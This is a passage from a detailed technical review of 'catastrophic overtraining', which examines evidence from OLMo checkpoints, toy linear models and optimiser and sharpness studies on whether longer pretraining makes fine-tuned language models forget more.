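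The inflection point is where the post-trained score F stops rising and starts to fall. On a general test, the base score S rises with more pretraining, while G, the change from post-training, is negative and may become more so. F starts to fall once each additional token adds more to forgetting than to S. Forgetting can therefore grow without catastrophic overtraining. If S rises by 2 points while forgetting grows from 3 points to 4, F still rises by 1 point.

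An inflection point depends on the pretraining run, the post-training recipe and the test, so OLMo-1B has several. With LLaVA, it has one on PIQA before 3.1 trillion tokens and none yet on the visual benchmarks. A gentler recipe might move the PIQA inflection point later. A claim such as "OLMo-1B is overtrained beyond 2.5 trillion tokens" is therefore incomplete without the recipe and the test.

The word "catastrophic" comes from "catastrophic forgetting", an older term for a network losing earlier skills as it learns new ones. It does not describe the size of the effect, and a model that loses 2 or 3 points is still usable.

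The definition is also hard to apply to real measurements. In their mathematical section, Springer and colleagues define the inflection point as the first stage that is followed by a stage with a higher loss. This works in a theory without noise, but in real measurements any random rise in loss would meet the same criterion. The finding therefore depends on how well the experiment can distinguish a real decline in performance from noise.

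### How firm the decline is

The last three OLMo-1B checkpoints in the study were trained on 1.87, 2.35 and 3.09 trillion tokens. The middle one had the best scores after fine-tuning, so only one tested checkpoint comes after the best one. If the curve has a single peak, it could be anywhere between 1.87 and 3.09 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues put the threshold at 2.5 trillion, which is a reasonable guess within that range, but they tested no checkpoint between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion.

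Their graphs include error bars, but no table gives the spread between runs. With three runs per checkpoint, a 2-point fall is fairly convincing if single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, because the fall is then about 2.4 standard errors. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the fall is only about 1.2 standard errors, which is not convincing.

Repeated runs also cannot correct for an unusual checkpoint. All three final runs started from the weights saved at step 738,000, so a momentary quirk in those weights would lower all three results. It would probably lower several test scores as well, which makes a simultaneous fall on ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag weaker confirmation than three independent falls would be.

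The learning-rate grid may also distort the comparison, because it has no value between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. If late checkpoints work best at, say, 2 × 10⁻⁵ while earlier ones do well at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the late ones are fine-tuned at a rate that is too low or too high, and they score worse than they would with a finer search. Springer and colleagues plot the best rate against token budget for the tiny models they pretrained themselves, but not for the public checkpoints.

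The pretraining learning rate also kept falling. If it fell evenly over the whole 3.1 trillion tokens, it was still at about 32% of its peak at 2.35 trillion, three times its final value. This could favour either checkpoint. *EvoLM* found an advantage for models with a completed schedule, which should have helped the final OLMo-1B checkpoint. But *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the decay itself makes a model forget more during SFT, which would have hurt that checkpoint.

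Even so, a real decline seems more likely than not. It appeared with two instruction datasets, and Springer and colleagues also saw declines on some tasks in tiny models that had each completed their own learning-rate schedule. The size of the decline in OLMo-1B and the point where it starts are much less certain.

### Two studies of the same run

At first sight, this decline conflicts with the gains that Sun and Dredze found in the same run. Their recipe differed from that of Springer and colleagues in almost every detail:

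| | Sun and Dredze | Springer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 6,000 examples of a single task, or TÜLU (version 2) | Anthropic-HH, TÜLU (version 1) or LLaVA |
| Batch size | 8 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ for TÜLU; light tuning over three values | Best of five or seven values at each checkpoint |
| Main scores | Accuracy, or word overlap with a reference text | Win rate in AlpacaEval, visual benchmarks, accuracy on general tests |
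| Late checkpoints | 1.78T, 2.12T, 2.48T, 3.09T and the final release | 1.87T, 2.35T and 3.09T |
| Training runs per result | 1 | 3 |

The apparent disagreement may not need an explanation from this table, because a curve that rises, flattens and then dips slightly fits both results. Most of the gains that Sun and Dredze found came in the first 1.4 trillion tokens, and the decline that Springer and colleagues found starts somewhere after 1.87 trillion.

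Sun and Dredze's figures also contain a dip in the same place. On tasks like MNLI, the average gain from fine-tuning fell by 3.3 points between 2.48 and 3.09 trillion tokens, about the same as the largest decline in the other study. But the fall is only 0.7 points if measured to the final release, whose weights are almost the same as those of the 3.09-trillion-token checkpoint. With only one training run per result, Sun and Dredze could not have distinguished a decline of 2 or 3 points from chance.

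The low value comes from step 738,000, the checkpoint on which the other team's decline also depends. This may be a coincidence, or this checkpoint may be slightly worse than its neighbours. If it is worse, both teams measured a flaw in one checkpoint, and one team mistook it for a trend. Springer and colleagues did not test the final release, which would be an easy way to find out.

The teams also disagree about the base model. Sun and Dredze report that its scores on tests such as HellaSwag stop improving after about 1.4 trillion tokens, whereas Springer and colleagues report steady improvement to the end. Both tested ARC and HellaSwag, with four and five worked examples respectively. Most likely, the late improvement is small and one team described it as no improvement. The disagreement matters because a post-trained score can fall either when forgetting grows or when the base score stops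 rising fast enough to offset forgetting.

Of the differences in the table, the fine-tuning learning rate is the most plausible cause of any real disagreement about general scores. Sun and Dredze used 2 × 10⁻⁶ for TÜLU, near the bottom of the range that Springer and colleagues searched. In Springer and colleagues' tiny models, how far the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate, and larger rates led to more forgetting. But a batch of 8 requires 32 times as many updates as a batch of 256 to cover the same data, and Sun and Dredze made five passes, so their weights may have moved further than you would expect from the low rate.

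The choice of data and tests also affects whether forgetting can show up in the scores. An untuned model that guesses on MNLI has no MNLI ability to forget, so fine-tuning on MNLI can hardly do anything but help. Springer and colleagues took their general scores from tests that the base model could already do, so forgetting could lower them. The closest match in Sun and Dredze's study is the set of TÜLU-tuned models on tests such as ARC and HellaSwag. Their average gain from fine-tuning fell from 0.027 at 2.48 trillion tokens to −0.005 for the final release, which is also a slight decline, though again well within the noise.

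The earlier study had no counterpart to AlpacaEval, in which a judge picks the better of two free-form answers. AlpacaEval scores can reflect a loss of fluency or detail that a multiple-choice test would miss, but they can also reflect a preference for longer or more confident answers. A decline in AlpacaEval alone would therefore be hard to interpret, but here the general scores fell as well.

Checkpoint spacing explains very little, because both teams tested the same last checkpoint and their second-to-last checkpoints are only about 130 billion tokens apart.

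A researcher could settle the dispute with little compute by taking five or six OLMo-1B checkpoints between 2.2 trillion tokens and the final release, fine-tuning each on TÜLU at both teams' learning rates, and repeating each combination about eight times. The decline is real if scores fall steadily across the checkpoints, but if only step 738,000 scores low, that checkpoint was the cause.

### Larger models

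Springer and colleagues used the same recipes and tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and report no decline for pretraining budgets up to 3 trillion tokens. They list checkpoints for this model up to 3.9 trillion tokens, but their statement covers only the shorter range. The conference version omits this statement from its main text. They present the Amber results in graphs but don't describe them separately.

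An obvious explanation is that the larger models had seen far less text for their size:

| Model | Tokens at last tested checkpoint | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the compute-optimal ratio | Decline after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3.1T | 3,100 | 155 | Yes, after a peak near 2,350 tokens per parameter |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.9T | 560 | 28 | None up to 3T (430 per parameter) |
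| Amber 7B | 1.3T | 190 | 9 | No separate statement |

If the ratio of tokens to parameters determines the inflection point, extrapolating from OLMo-1B puts it at about 16.5 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 165 trillion for a 70-billion-parameter model. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 1,900 per parameter), would fall somewhat short of its inflection point. Catastrophic overtraining would then mainly concern small models that developers train for a very long time so that they are cheap to run. Springer and colleagues expect the push towards smaller models to make the problem worse.

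However, one run with a visible peak cannot establish that rule. The 7B result fits equally well if larger models are sturdier at any ratio, or if something specific to the OLMo 1 data caused the peak. The two OLMo runs also differ in architecture and learning-rate schedule. All six OLMo-2-7B checkpoints come from before mid-training, the stage in which the learning rate falls to zero. If Rofin and colleagues are right that learning-rate decay causes the damage, these checkpoints would show less damage whatever the model's size.

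The 7B result counts against the simpler idea that fine-tuned models start to get worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens regardless of size. OLMo-2-7B showed no decline at its 3.05-trillion-token checkpoint, although one checkpoint is weak evidence. The 30-billion-parameter run in *No Second Run* is much stronger evidence, because its post-trained score was still rising as it approached 11.5 trillion tokens.

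That run also poses a problem for the ratio rule. By 11.5 trillion tokens, the model had been trained on about 380 tokens per parameter, which is unremarkable. But it uses only about 3 billion parameters for any one token, and counting only those raises the ratio to about 3,800, well beyond the point where OLMo-1B declined. Nobody has established which count is relevant. The learning rate was constant, and the SFT data covered the maths and code that made up part of the post-training tests, so forgetting elsewhere could have gone unnoticed. Still, the fine-tuned model kept improving throughout a very long pretraining run.

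The tiny models that Springer and colleagues pretrained from scratch would test the ratio rule better, because they share their data and schedule. They have 15, 30 and 90 million parameters and were trained on up to 128 billion tokens, or up to about 8,500, 4,300 and 1,400 tokens per parameter. If the ratio determines the inflection point, the same recipe should produce it at twice as many tokens in the 30-million model as in the 15-million one. The main text presents only the 30-million results, so it doesn't make this comparison.

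A problem with the post-training recipe can look like a problem with the base model, as happened with an 8-billion-parameter model from the open project Marin. According to Marin's *Experiment 950*, the base model did well on standard tests but followed instructions very badly after SFT with a recipe that had worked on OLMo and Llama 3. The team wondered whether the model was fundamentally broken, but much higher fine-tuning learning rates and fixes to the chat formatting solved most of the problem.

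To find the cause, the team trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, with different learning-rate schedules, and gave all three the same SFT. The schedule that kept the rate high for longest produced the largest weights. Its model averaged 0.57 on AlpacaEval over four runs, while the other two averaged 0.88 and 1.10. The lowest and highest averages differ by about 3.5 standard errors, but the lowest two differ by only about 1.8. Springer and colleagues chose a weaker opponent to avoid scores this low.

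Marin did not vary the amount of pretraining, so its result doesn't test catastrophic overtraining, but it does show that models with equal token counts can respond differently to the same recipe. The suggested mechanism is also the opposite: large weights need larger updates before the model's behaviour changes, whereas a late OLMo-1B checkpoint supposedly changes too much. A standard recipe would give disappointing results on both models, but the model with large weights needs a higher learning rate and the OLMo-1B checkpoint needs a lower one.

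The public checkpoints show a probable decline in one small model at more than 100 times the compute-optimal ratio, and no reported decline in a 7-billion-parameter model at about 20 times that ratio. These results do not support the broad claim Springer and colleagues made in an early workshop abstract, where they called catastrophic overtraining "both fundamental and universal" and predicted increasingly severe damage as token budgets grow. A developer with a model between those ratios would have to fine-tune a few late checkpoints to find out whether longer pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

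## Why the same weight change does more damage later

Springer and colleagues could not determine from public checkpoints why the fine-tuned OLMo-1B got worse, partly because the learning rate differed at every token budget. They therefore turned to the tiny models they had pretrained themselves, and found that a weight change of fixed size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. They call this progressive sensitivity and offer it as the reason longer pretraining can lead to a worse finished model.

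### Small models with matched schedules

Each of the three model sizes had a separate pretraining run for every token budget. All runs used C4, a collection of filtered web text, and lowered the learning rate from the same peak to zero. The runs are not perfectly matched, because a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates. The main results come from the 30-million-parameter model. Even its shortest run used about 130 tokens per parameter, more than six times the compute-optimal ratio, so the experiment compares overtrained models with extremely overtrained ones.

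The team measured perplexity on held-out C4 text to see how much of the pretraining survived a weight change. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A value of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is smoother than benchmark accuracy, which matters with models this small. But it measures only how well a model predicts web text, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B appeared in its answers to questions and instructions.

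### Adding random noise

The simplest weight change is random noise. If θ stands for the weights, the perturbed model is

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Σ describes the spread of each layer's weights at random initialisation, so layers that began with larger weights get more noise. The number γ sets the overall size of the noise. Because Σ is fixed at initialisation, a model trained on 128 billion tokens gets noise of the same size as one trained on 4 billion.

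At any given γ, the rise in perplexity caused by the noise grew steadily with the token budget. The perplexity of the base models fell over the same range, but more and more slowly. The noisy models therefore improved at first, then got worse once the damage grew faster than the base models improved. Their perplexity follows a U-shaped curve as the token budget increases, with the inflection point at the bottom. More noise makes the damage grow faster, which moves the inflection point to a smaller budget. With little noise, the inflection point may lie beyond the largest budget tested.

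A better model has more to lose, which probably explains some of the growth in damage. But it does not explain the right-hand side of the U. If noise only erased what the extra pretraining had added, the most heavily pretrained models would fall no further than the level of models with less pretraining, but they fell below it.

### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Unlike noise, which moves the weights in random directions, fine-tuning moves them towards a task. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on eight classification tasks, the GSM8K maths problems and a sample of Python code. They used 27 learning rates from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻³, with up to four passes over the data.

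Here the learning rate takes the place of γ. This substitution works only if a given rate moves the weights equally far at every token budget. Otherwise late models might be damaged more simply because their weights moved further. The team found that the distance moved at a given rate was roughly independent of the amount of pretraining, which supports the comparison. Fine-tuning might still move a late checkpoint in a more harmful direction, which a measurement of distance would not detect.

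At every fixed learning rate, the rise in C4 perplexity again grew with the token budget. At high enough rates, this growth outweighed the base model's improvement and produced the same U shape. Perplexity on the target task sometimes began to rise as well, which is more surprising because fine-tuning trains directly on that task. A likely reason is that the task depends on general language ability, which the same updates damage.

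Lower learning rates harmed C4 perplexity less, but raising the rate improved results on the target task up to a point. A developer who takes smaller steps to avoid the damage may therefore get a model that has learned less of the task.

### What happens when the rate is tuned

Tuning the rate at each token budget can offset growing sensitivity, but only if the best rate falls fast enough. For small weight changes, the damage is roughly proportional to the square of the distance moved. Since distance is roughly proportional to the learning rate η,

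$$\text{damage}(T)\approx s(T)\,\eta(T)^2$$

where T is the token budget and s(T) is the model's sensitivity. If sensitivity quadruples, the damage stays the same only if the best rate halves. The table applies this, with illustrative numbers, to the three ways in which the best rate can change.

| Best rate as the budget grows | Damage if sensitivity quadruples | Target-task score | General score |
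|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 times as much | Eventually declines | Eventually declines |
| Falls slowly (by a quarter) | 2.25 times as much | May keep improving | Eventually declines |
| Falls quickly (by half) | Unchanged | Improves | Improves |

The square law underestimates the damage from larger weight changes. The team found that such changes raised the loss well above what the curvature at the starting point predicts, so the rate would have to fall faster than in the table. A developer also can't simply choose the third case, because the best rate depends on how far the weights must move to learn the task.

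The main results for the 30-million model cover six of the ten datasets, averaged over three fine-tuning runs, with the rate tuned for the target task at each budget:

| Dataset | Task | Target-task perplexity eventually worsens | C4 perplexity eventually worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Maths text | No | Yes |
| StarCoder-Python | Code | No | Yes |
| MR | Sentiment of film reviews | No | Yes |
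| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | Yes | Yes |
| TREC | Type of question | Yes | No |
| SocialIQa | Questions about social situations | No | No |

Tuning therefore fully prevented a decline on only one dataset. Three datasets fit a slowly falling rate, RTE fits a constant rate, and SocialIQa fits a quickly falling rate.

TREC fits none of the three, because its target-task score got worse while general ability held up. This may be an artefact of the measure. For classification, the team computed perplexity over the possible labels, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it can rise even when the share of correct answers stays the same. The declines on TREC and RTE therefore need not mean that the models gave more wrong answers.

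### A model that learns one feature at a time

To explain the U shape, Springer and colleagues analyzed a network simple enough to solve by hand. It has two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no nonlinear steps, so it multiplies its input by W₁W₂. Pretraining fits W₁W₂ to a fixed d × d matrix A, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

Any such matrix splits into d independent parts. Each part takes one direction in the input, scales it by some factor and maps it to one direction in the output. The factors are the singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Springer and colleagues call the parts features, and σ measures a feature's strength. In a language model, a strong feature might correspond to a common grammatical pattern and a weak one to a rare fact, though this is only an analogy.

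When training starts from tiny weights, the network learns the features one after another, the strongest first. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) gives an equation for the growth of each feature in a network with N layers. If σ* is the true strength and σ(t) the strength learned so far, then for two layers

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=\sigma\,(\sigma^*-\sigma)$$

Growth is slow at first because σ is tiny, and the early speed is proportional to σ*. If two features with final strengths 1.0 and 0.7 both start at one millionth, the second has reached only about 2% of its final strength when the first is half learned. With a single layer, the factor σ disappears from the right-hand side and all features approach their final strength at the same relative speed, so learning in stages depends on having more than one layer.

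Now idealise a little and suppose that after stage n, the network has learned the first n features exactly and nothing of the rest. Add independent noise with standard deviation γ to every entry of both weight matrices. The product becomes

$$(W_1+Z_1)(W_2+Z_2)=W_1W_2+Z_1W_2+W_1Z_2+Z_1Z_2$$

Because the noise has mean zero, the cross terms vanish when one averages the squared error, and each part contributes separately:

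- Every unlearned feature still costs σᵢ².
- Z₁W₂ and W₁Z₂ each add dγ² times the sum of the learned strengths.
- Z₁Z₂ adds d³γ⁴, whatever the network has learned.

The expected loss with noise is therefore

$$\tilde L_n=\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2+2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i+d^3\gamma^4$$

Learning feature n removes σₙ² from the first sum and adds 2dγ²σₙ to the second term. The change is

$$\tilde L_n-\tilde L_{n-1}=2d\gamma^2\sigma_n-\sigma_n^2$$

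A feature stronger than 2dγ² is worth learning even though noise will disturb it. A weaker one costs more under noise than it gains.

With d = 10 and γ = 0.2, the threshold is 2 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.8. A feature of strength 1.0 changes the noisy loss by 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, an improvement. One of strength 0.7 changes it by 0.56 − 0.49 = +0.07. To see the whole curve, let the ten strengths be 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

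| Features learned | Strength of the latest | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.73 | 1.60 | 11.33 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.48 | 4.40 | 7.88 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 6.16 | 7.20 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 6.72 | 7.27 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 7.44 | 7.58 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 7.92 | 7.92 |

The fourth column shows progressive sensitivity, and the last shows the U-shaped curve, with its lowest point after four features. If γ rises to 0.3, the threshold becomes 1.8 and the lowest point comes after one feature, which matches the finding that the inflection point comes earlier with more noise. The right-hand side of the U is shallow, though. The six weakest features together undo about a sixth of what the first four gained, and in this example no single feature can add more than 0.16 to the loss.

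### Fine-tuning in the linear model

To fine-tune the network, Springer and colleagues train it to match a second matrix, which has the same input and output directions as A but different strengths, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. They also allow a regularisation penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the pretrained solution.

A feature that pretraining has not yet reached stays at zero, because its growth is proportional to its current size. A learned feature moves from σᵢ to a weighted average of the old and new strengths, (φᵢ + λσᵢ)/(1 + λ). The damage to the pretraining loss after n learned features is then

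$$\Delta_n=\sum_{i\le n}\left(\frac{\phi_i-\sigma_i}{1+\lambda}\right)^2$$

Each new feature adds a squared term to this sum, so the damage can only grow. Progressive sensitivity therefore occurs whenever the two tasks differ in strength on the features being learned, which is the first fine-tuning theorem.

Since learning feature n also improves the base model by σₙ², the final pretraining loss rises only if the nth square is larger than that, which works out as

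$$\phi_n>(2+\lambda)\,\sigma_n$$

Without regularisation, then, the feature must be more than twice as strong in the new task as it was in pretraining. In the second theorem, two tasks are (α, r)-misaligned if φᵢ is more than α times σᵢ for every feature after the rth. This use of "misaligned" is unrelated to AI alignment. If the condition holds for a large enough α, the final loss keeps rising as pretraining continues past stage r. The proof uses α = 4, which leaves a margin for imperfectly learned features and random variation in the training batches.

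In the linear model, longer pretraining causes harm only when fine-tuning greatly amplifies weak features, which is a narrow kind of difference between tasks. If fine-tuning instead erases a feature it has no use for, the missing feature adds σ² to the loss, the same as if the network had never learned it, so longer pretraining has done no harm. A checkpoint from before a weak feature appeared is safe because fine-tuning has nothing to amplify.

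Regularisation limits the amplification. Take a feature with σ = 0.2 and φ = 0.5. If pretraining stops before the network learns it, the feature adds 0.04 to the pretraining loss. If the network learns it and is then fine-tuned without regularisation, the feature adds (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, so the extra pretraining made the result worse. With λ = 1, fine-tuning stops halfway, at 0.35, and the feature adds only about 0.02. But the feature is then 0.15 short of the new task's strength, which adds about 0.02 to the loss on that task.

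The second theorem also describes this trade-off, in which stronger regularisation delays the inflection point but worsens the fit to the new task. Two of the inequalities are reversed in the formal version in the paper's appendix, which would mean that the loss rises before stage r and that stronger regularisation makes the inflection point come earlier. The algebra above supports the version in the main text.

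### How far "inevitable" goes

The linear model is enough to produce a U-shaped curve. Springer and colleagues go further and call catastrophic overtraining "inevitable", but their theorems support that claim only under certain conditions.

Random noise makes the loss turn upwards only if the noise is large enough. In the ten-feature example, every feature is worth learning if γ is 0.07 or less, so the loss never turns upwards. It seems plausible that real text has a very long tail of ever weaker patterns, and that any fixed amount of noise will therefore eventually exceed the benefit of learning the next one. However, the theorem covers only a fixed, finite set of features, so it doesn't establish when the loss would turn upwards in a language model.

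With fine-tuning, the result holds for tasks that amplify all the later features several times over. Nobody has shown that instruction tuning does this to a language model. If a task increased the later features by only half, the final loss would keep falling throughout, even though the damage grew at every stage.

The linear model also fails to reproduce the observed drops in target-task score. Without regularisation, the model's final error on the new task comes entirely from features that pretraining never reached, so more pretraining always improves the score. In the experiments, the score got worse with more pretraining on RTE and TREC, even after tuning, and it also fell in OLMo-1B. The theory therefore explains at most the decline in general ability.

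It also leaves no role for the learning rate, which had a large effect in the experiments. The second task fixes the strength of every feature, so fine-tuning that runs long enough reaches the same solution whether it takes large or small steps. Rofin and colleagues studied a different toy network, with fewer fine-tuning examples than features, so many solutions fit the data equally well and the step size affected which one training reached. Large steps erased pretrained features that the new task did not use, while small steps largely kept them. This loss looks more like forgetting in the everyday sense.

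Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared ordinary instruction tuning with two gentler methods: shifting gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss, and mixing pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data throughout. Even with the learning rate chosen for the target task, both methods reduced the degradation from overtraining and still did well on it. Calling this degradation inevitable is therefore too strong for fine-tuning in general, though it may be fair for an abrupt switch to a sufficiently different task.

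### Whether sensitivity always grows

Springer and colleagues also conjecture that progressive sensitivity is "a universal phenomenon". Their evidence comes from two kinds of weight change in small models, all trained with the same optimiser (AdamW, the standard choice) and on the same source of text. The linear model adds little support because it shows only that sensitivity can grow.

The pattern may depend on the optimiser. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. Their AdamW checkpoints became more fragile with longer training, as in the earlier study. On code, music and maths data, checkpoints from an optimiser designed to find weights whose loss stays low under small disturbances showed no growing fragility at any budget tested, and forgetting decreased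 as pretraining continued. Sensitivity might still start to grow at larger budgets, but longer pretraining alone does not seem to be enough to cause it.

The size of the effect also depends on the optimiser. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) repeated the noise test on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. They compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update equally large along all the main directions of a weight matrix. They also scaled the noise to the current size of each matrix rather than its size at initialisation. Noise did more damage to the Muon models at every budget, and the gap widened with longer pretraining. Springer co-authored both this study and the one by Watts and colleagues, so neither is a fully independent check.

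Muon also poses a problem for the linear theory. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that an idealised version of this kind of optimiser builds up all the features of a two-layer linear network at the same time, so it finishes the weak ones first. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes a case in which the features do not appear in sequence even under ordinary gradient descent.

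The formula for learning a feature under noise depends only on that feature's strength, so the order in which the network learns features determines the shape of the noisy loss curve. If the network in the ten-feature example learned its weakest features first, the noisy loss would rise from 11.33 to 12.05 and then fall to 7.92, turning the U upside down. The damage from noise would still grow at every stage, but the last part of pretraining would be the most useful. Both orders end at the same loss, so the theory cannot explain why fully trained Muon models are more fragile.

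Li and colleagues propose a different cause, crowding. They study a single matrix with d rows and columns that stores N facts, each as a pair of random vectors, which interfere with one another more as N grows. They measure how far the correct answer's score is above the average wrong score, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. For large N, this ratio is roughly d/√N after one step of gradient descent, so four times as many facts would halve it. Across 72 language-model checkpoints, those with a higher ratio tended to tolerate more noise (rank correlation 0.83). The theorem compares gradient descent with Muon after a single step, so it does not establish that crowding makes language models more fragile as pretraining continues. But crowding would explain growing sensitivity regardless of the order in which a network learns its features.

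Fine-tuning the image classifiers became more stable with longer pretraining, but this is not a direct counterexample because stability was measured by loss barriers, which do not measure lost ability. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the language models behaved differently because they may have overfitted their pretraining text and become brittle.

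## Token count or learning-rate decay as the cause

In most released runs, the learning rate falls as the token count rises, and either change could make a later checkpoint easier to damage in post-training. If the extra tokens are the cause, a developer has to choose between a better base model and one that is harder to damage. If the learning-rate decay is the cause, the developer can keep the extra tokens and change the schedule near the end of the run.

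Some newer runs use a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which helps separate the effects of token count and learning-rate decay. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls only in a final cooldown. Harm from extra tokens should build up while the rate is constant, whereas harm from decay should appear only during the cooldown.

### Curvature and forgetting

Let θ be the pretrained weights, Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L the pretraining loss. For a small change, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

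$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+\nabla L(\theta)^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss at the starting point. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Long pretraining leaves the slope close to zero, so Watts and colleagues drop the middle term. What remains is the rise in pretraining loss:

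$$\text{forgetting}\approx\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature in that direction. This is the same square law as before, with curvature in place of the model's sensitivity. A move of length 0.1 along a direction with curvature 40 raises the loss by 0.2.

Researchers call this curvature sharpness but measure it in different ways. Many use the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the highest curvature in any direction and therefore an upper bound on κ. Random noise moves the weights in all directions at once, so the average increase in loss depends on the trace of H, the sum of its eigenvalues. Springer and colleagues show that if the loss is exactly quadratic, noise with standard deviation γ in every weight raises it by ½γ² times the trace on average. A model can therefore have very high curvature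 in one direction and still tolerate noise well.

The formula works well for small changes but is only a rough guide for large ones. It underestimated the damage in Springer and colleagues' tiny models, but usually overestimated the final loss when Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code. In those code experiments, its error grew with the token budget and the fine-tuning learning rate.

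### How the learning rate limits sharpness

Take a single weight x with loss ½ax², where a is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

$$x-\eta a x=(1-\eta a)\,x$$

If the curvature a is larger than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so the weight x jumps across the minimum and lands further away with each step. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. A curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so x converges, while a curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so x diverges.

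In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training real networks tended to push the largest eigenvalue up while it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. Once the eigenvalue reached 2/η, the weights began to oscillate, but training entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the eigenvalue stayed at or just above 2/η and the loss continued to fall, unevenly.

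In one experiment, they trained a small network until its sharpness reached the limit of 200, then cut the learning rate by a third, which raised the limit to 300. Sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped near the new limit. In the same idealised picture, cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold, so a fine-tune that moved the weights the same distance could do up to ten times as much damage.

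For a rate that falls linearly to a tenth of its peak, as in OLMo 1, the ceiling rises very unevenly:

| Share of the run completed | Learning rate, % of peak | Ceiling on sharpness, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 25% | 77.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 55 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 32.5 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

More than three-quarters of the rise comes in the last quarter of the run, which is also where the fine-tuned OLMo-1B got worse. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if sharpness rose with the ceiling and caused the decline.

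Cohen and colleagues computed every step from the whole training set, whereas language-model developers use small random batches and an optimiser that rescales each weight's step. With random batches, sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, although larger steps still tend to keep it lower. A ceiling also only allows sharpness to rise, and something else has to cause the increase. Still, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), from Meta, reports both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability beyond small networks, in OLMo 2 models of up to 7 billion parameters, using a measure of curvature that takes less computation.

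### Large and small steps at equal loss

The amount of forgetting depends on the fine-tuning learning rate as well as on the checkpoint, so Rofin and colleagues examined that rate first. They fine-tuned four finished models of about 1 billion parameters (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred replies in Anthropic-HH, each at several constant learning rates. They then compared the models at equal SFT training loss, so that each had fitted the new data equally well.

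At equal loss, models trained with larger steps averaged lower scores on six general tests, including ARC and HellaSwag. Their activations had also moved further from the base model's. The team measured this shift by finding the main directions along which each model's activations vary and averaging the angles between the two sets of directions.

The reason lies in what a single step achieves. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the step's size, but the loss fell by less and less as the step got longer, because long steps overshoot. Suppose, for illustration, that a step of size α turns the activations by α and lowers the loss by α − cα²/2, where c is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss:

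| Step size α | Curvature c | Fall in loss | Turn per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

The large step involves almost twice as much turning as the small one for the same progress. The last row shows why a sharper starting point has a similar effect to a higher fine-tuning learning rate. Rofin and colleagues saw this effect across checkpoints with a fixed learning rate. Later checkpoints overshot more, and their activations turned further with each step.

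Sharpness can therefore make the pretraining loss rise faster for a given movement of the weights, and make fine-tuning disturb the model's representations more for a given amount of learning. The second effect occurs only if the fine-tuning loss is also sharp, which is plausible because both losses measure next-token prediction by the same network.

### What happens at the cooldown

Hessian eigenvalues take too much compute to calculate for models with billions of parameters, so Rofin and colleagues instead added tiny random noise to the weights and measured how much the next-token predictions changed on a sample of ordinary text. For Pythia's 14-million-parameter model, they could calculate the largest eigenvalue, and the two measures rose and fell together.

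By this measure, sharpness increased in all five pretraining runs examined. Two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, used a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) learning-rate schedule. Sharpness stayed flat in both while the learning rate was constant, then jumped when the cooldown began.

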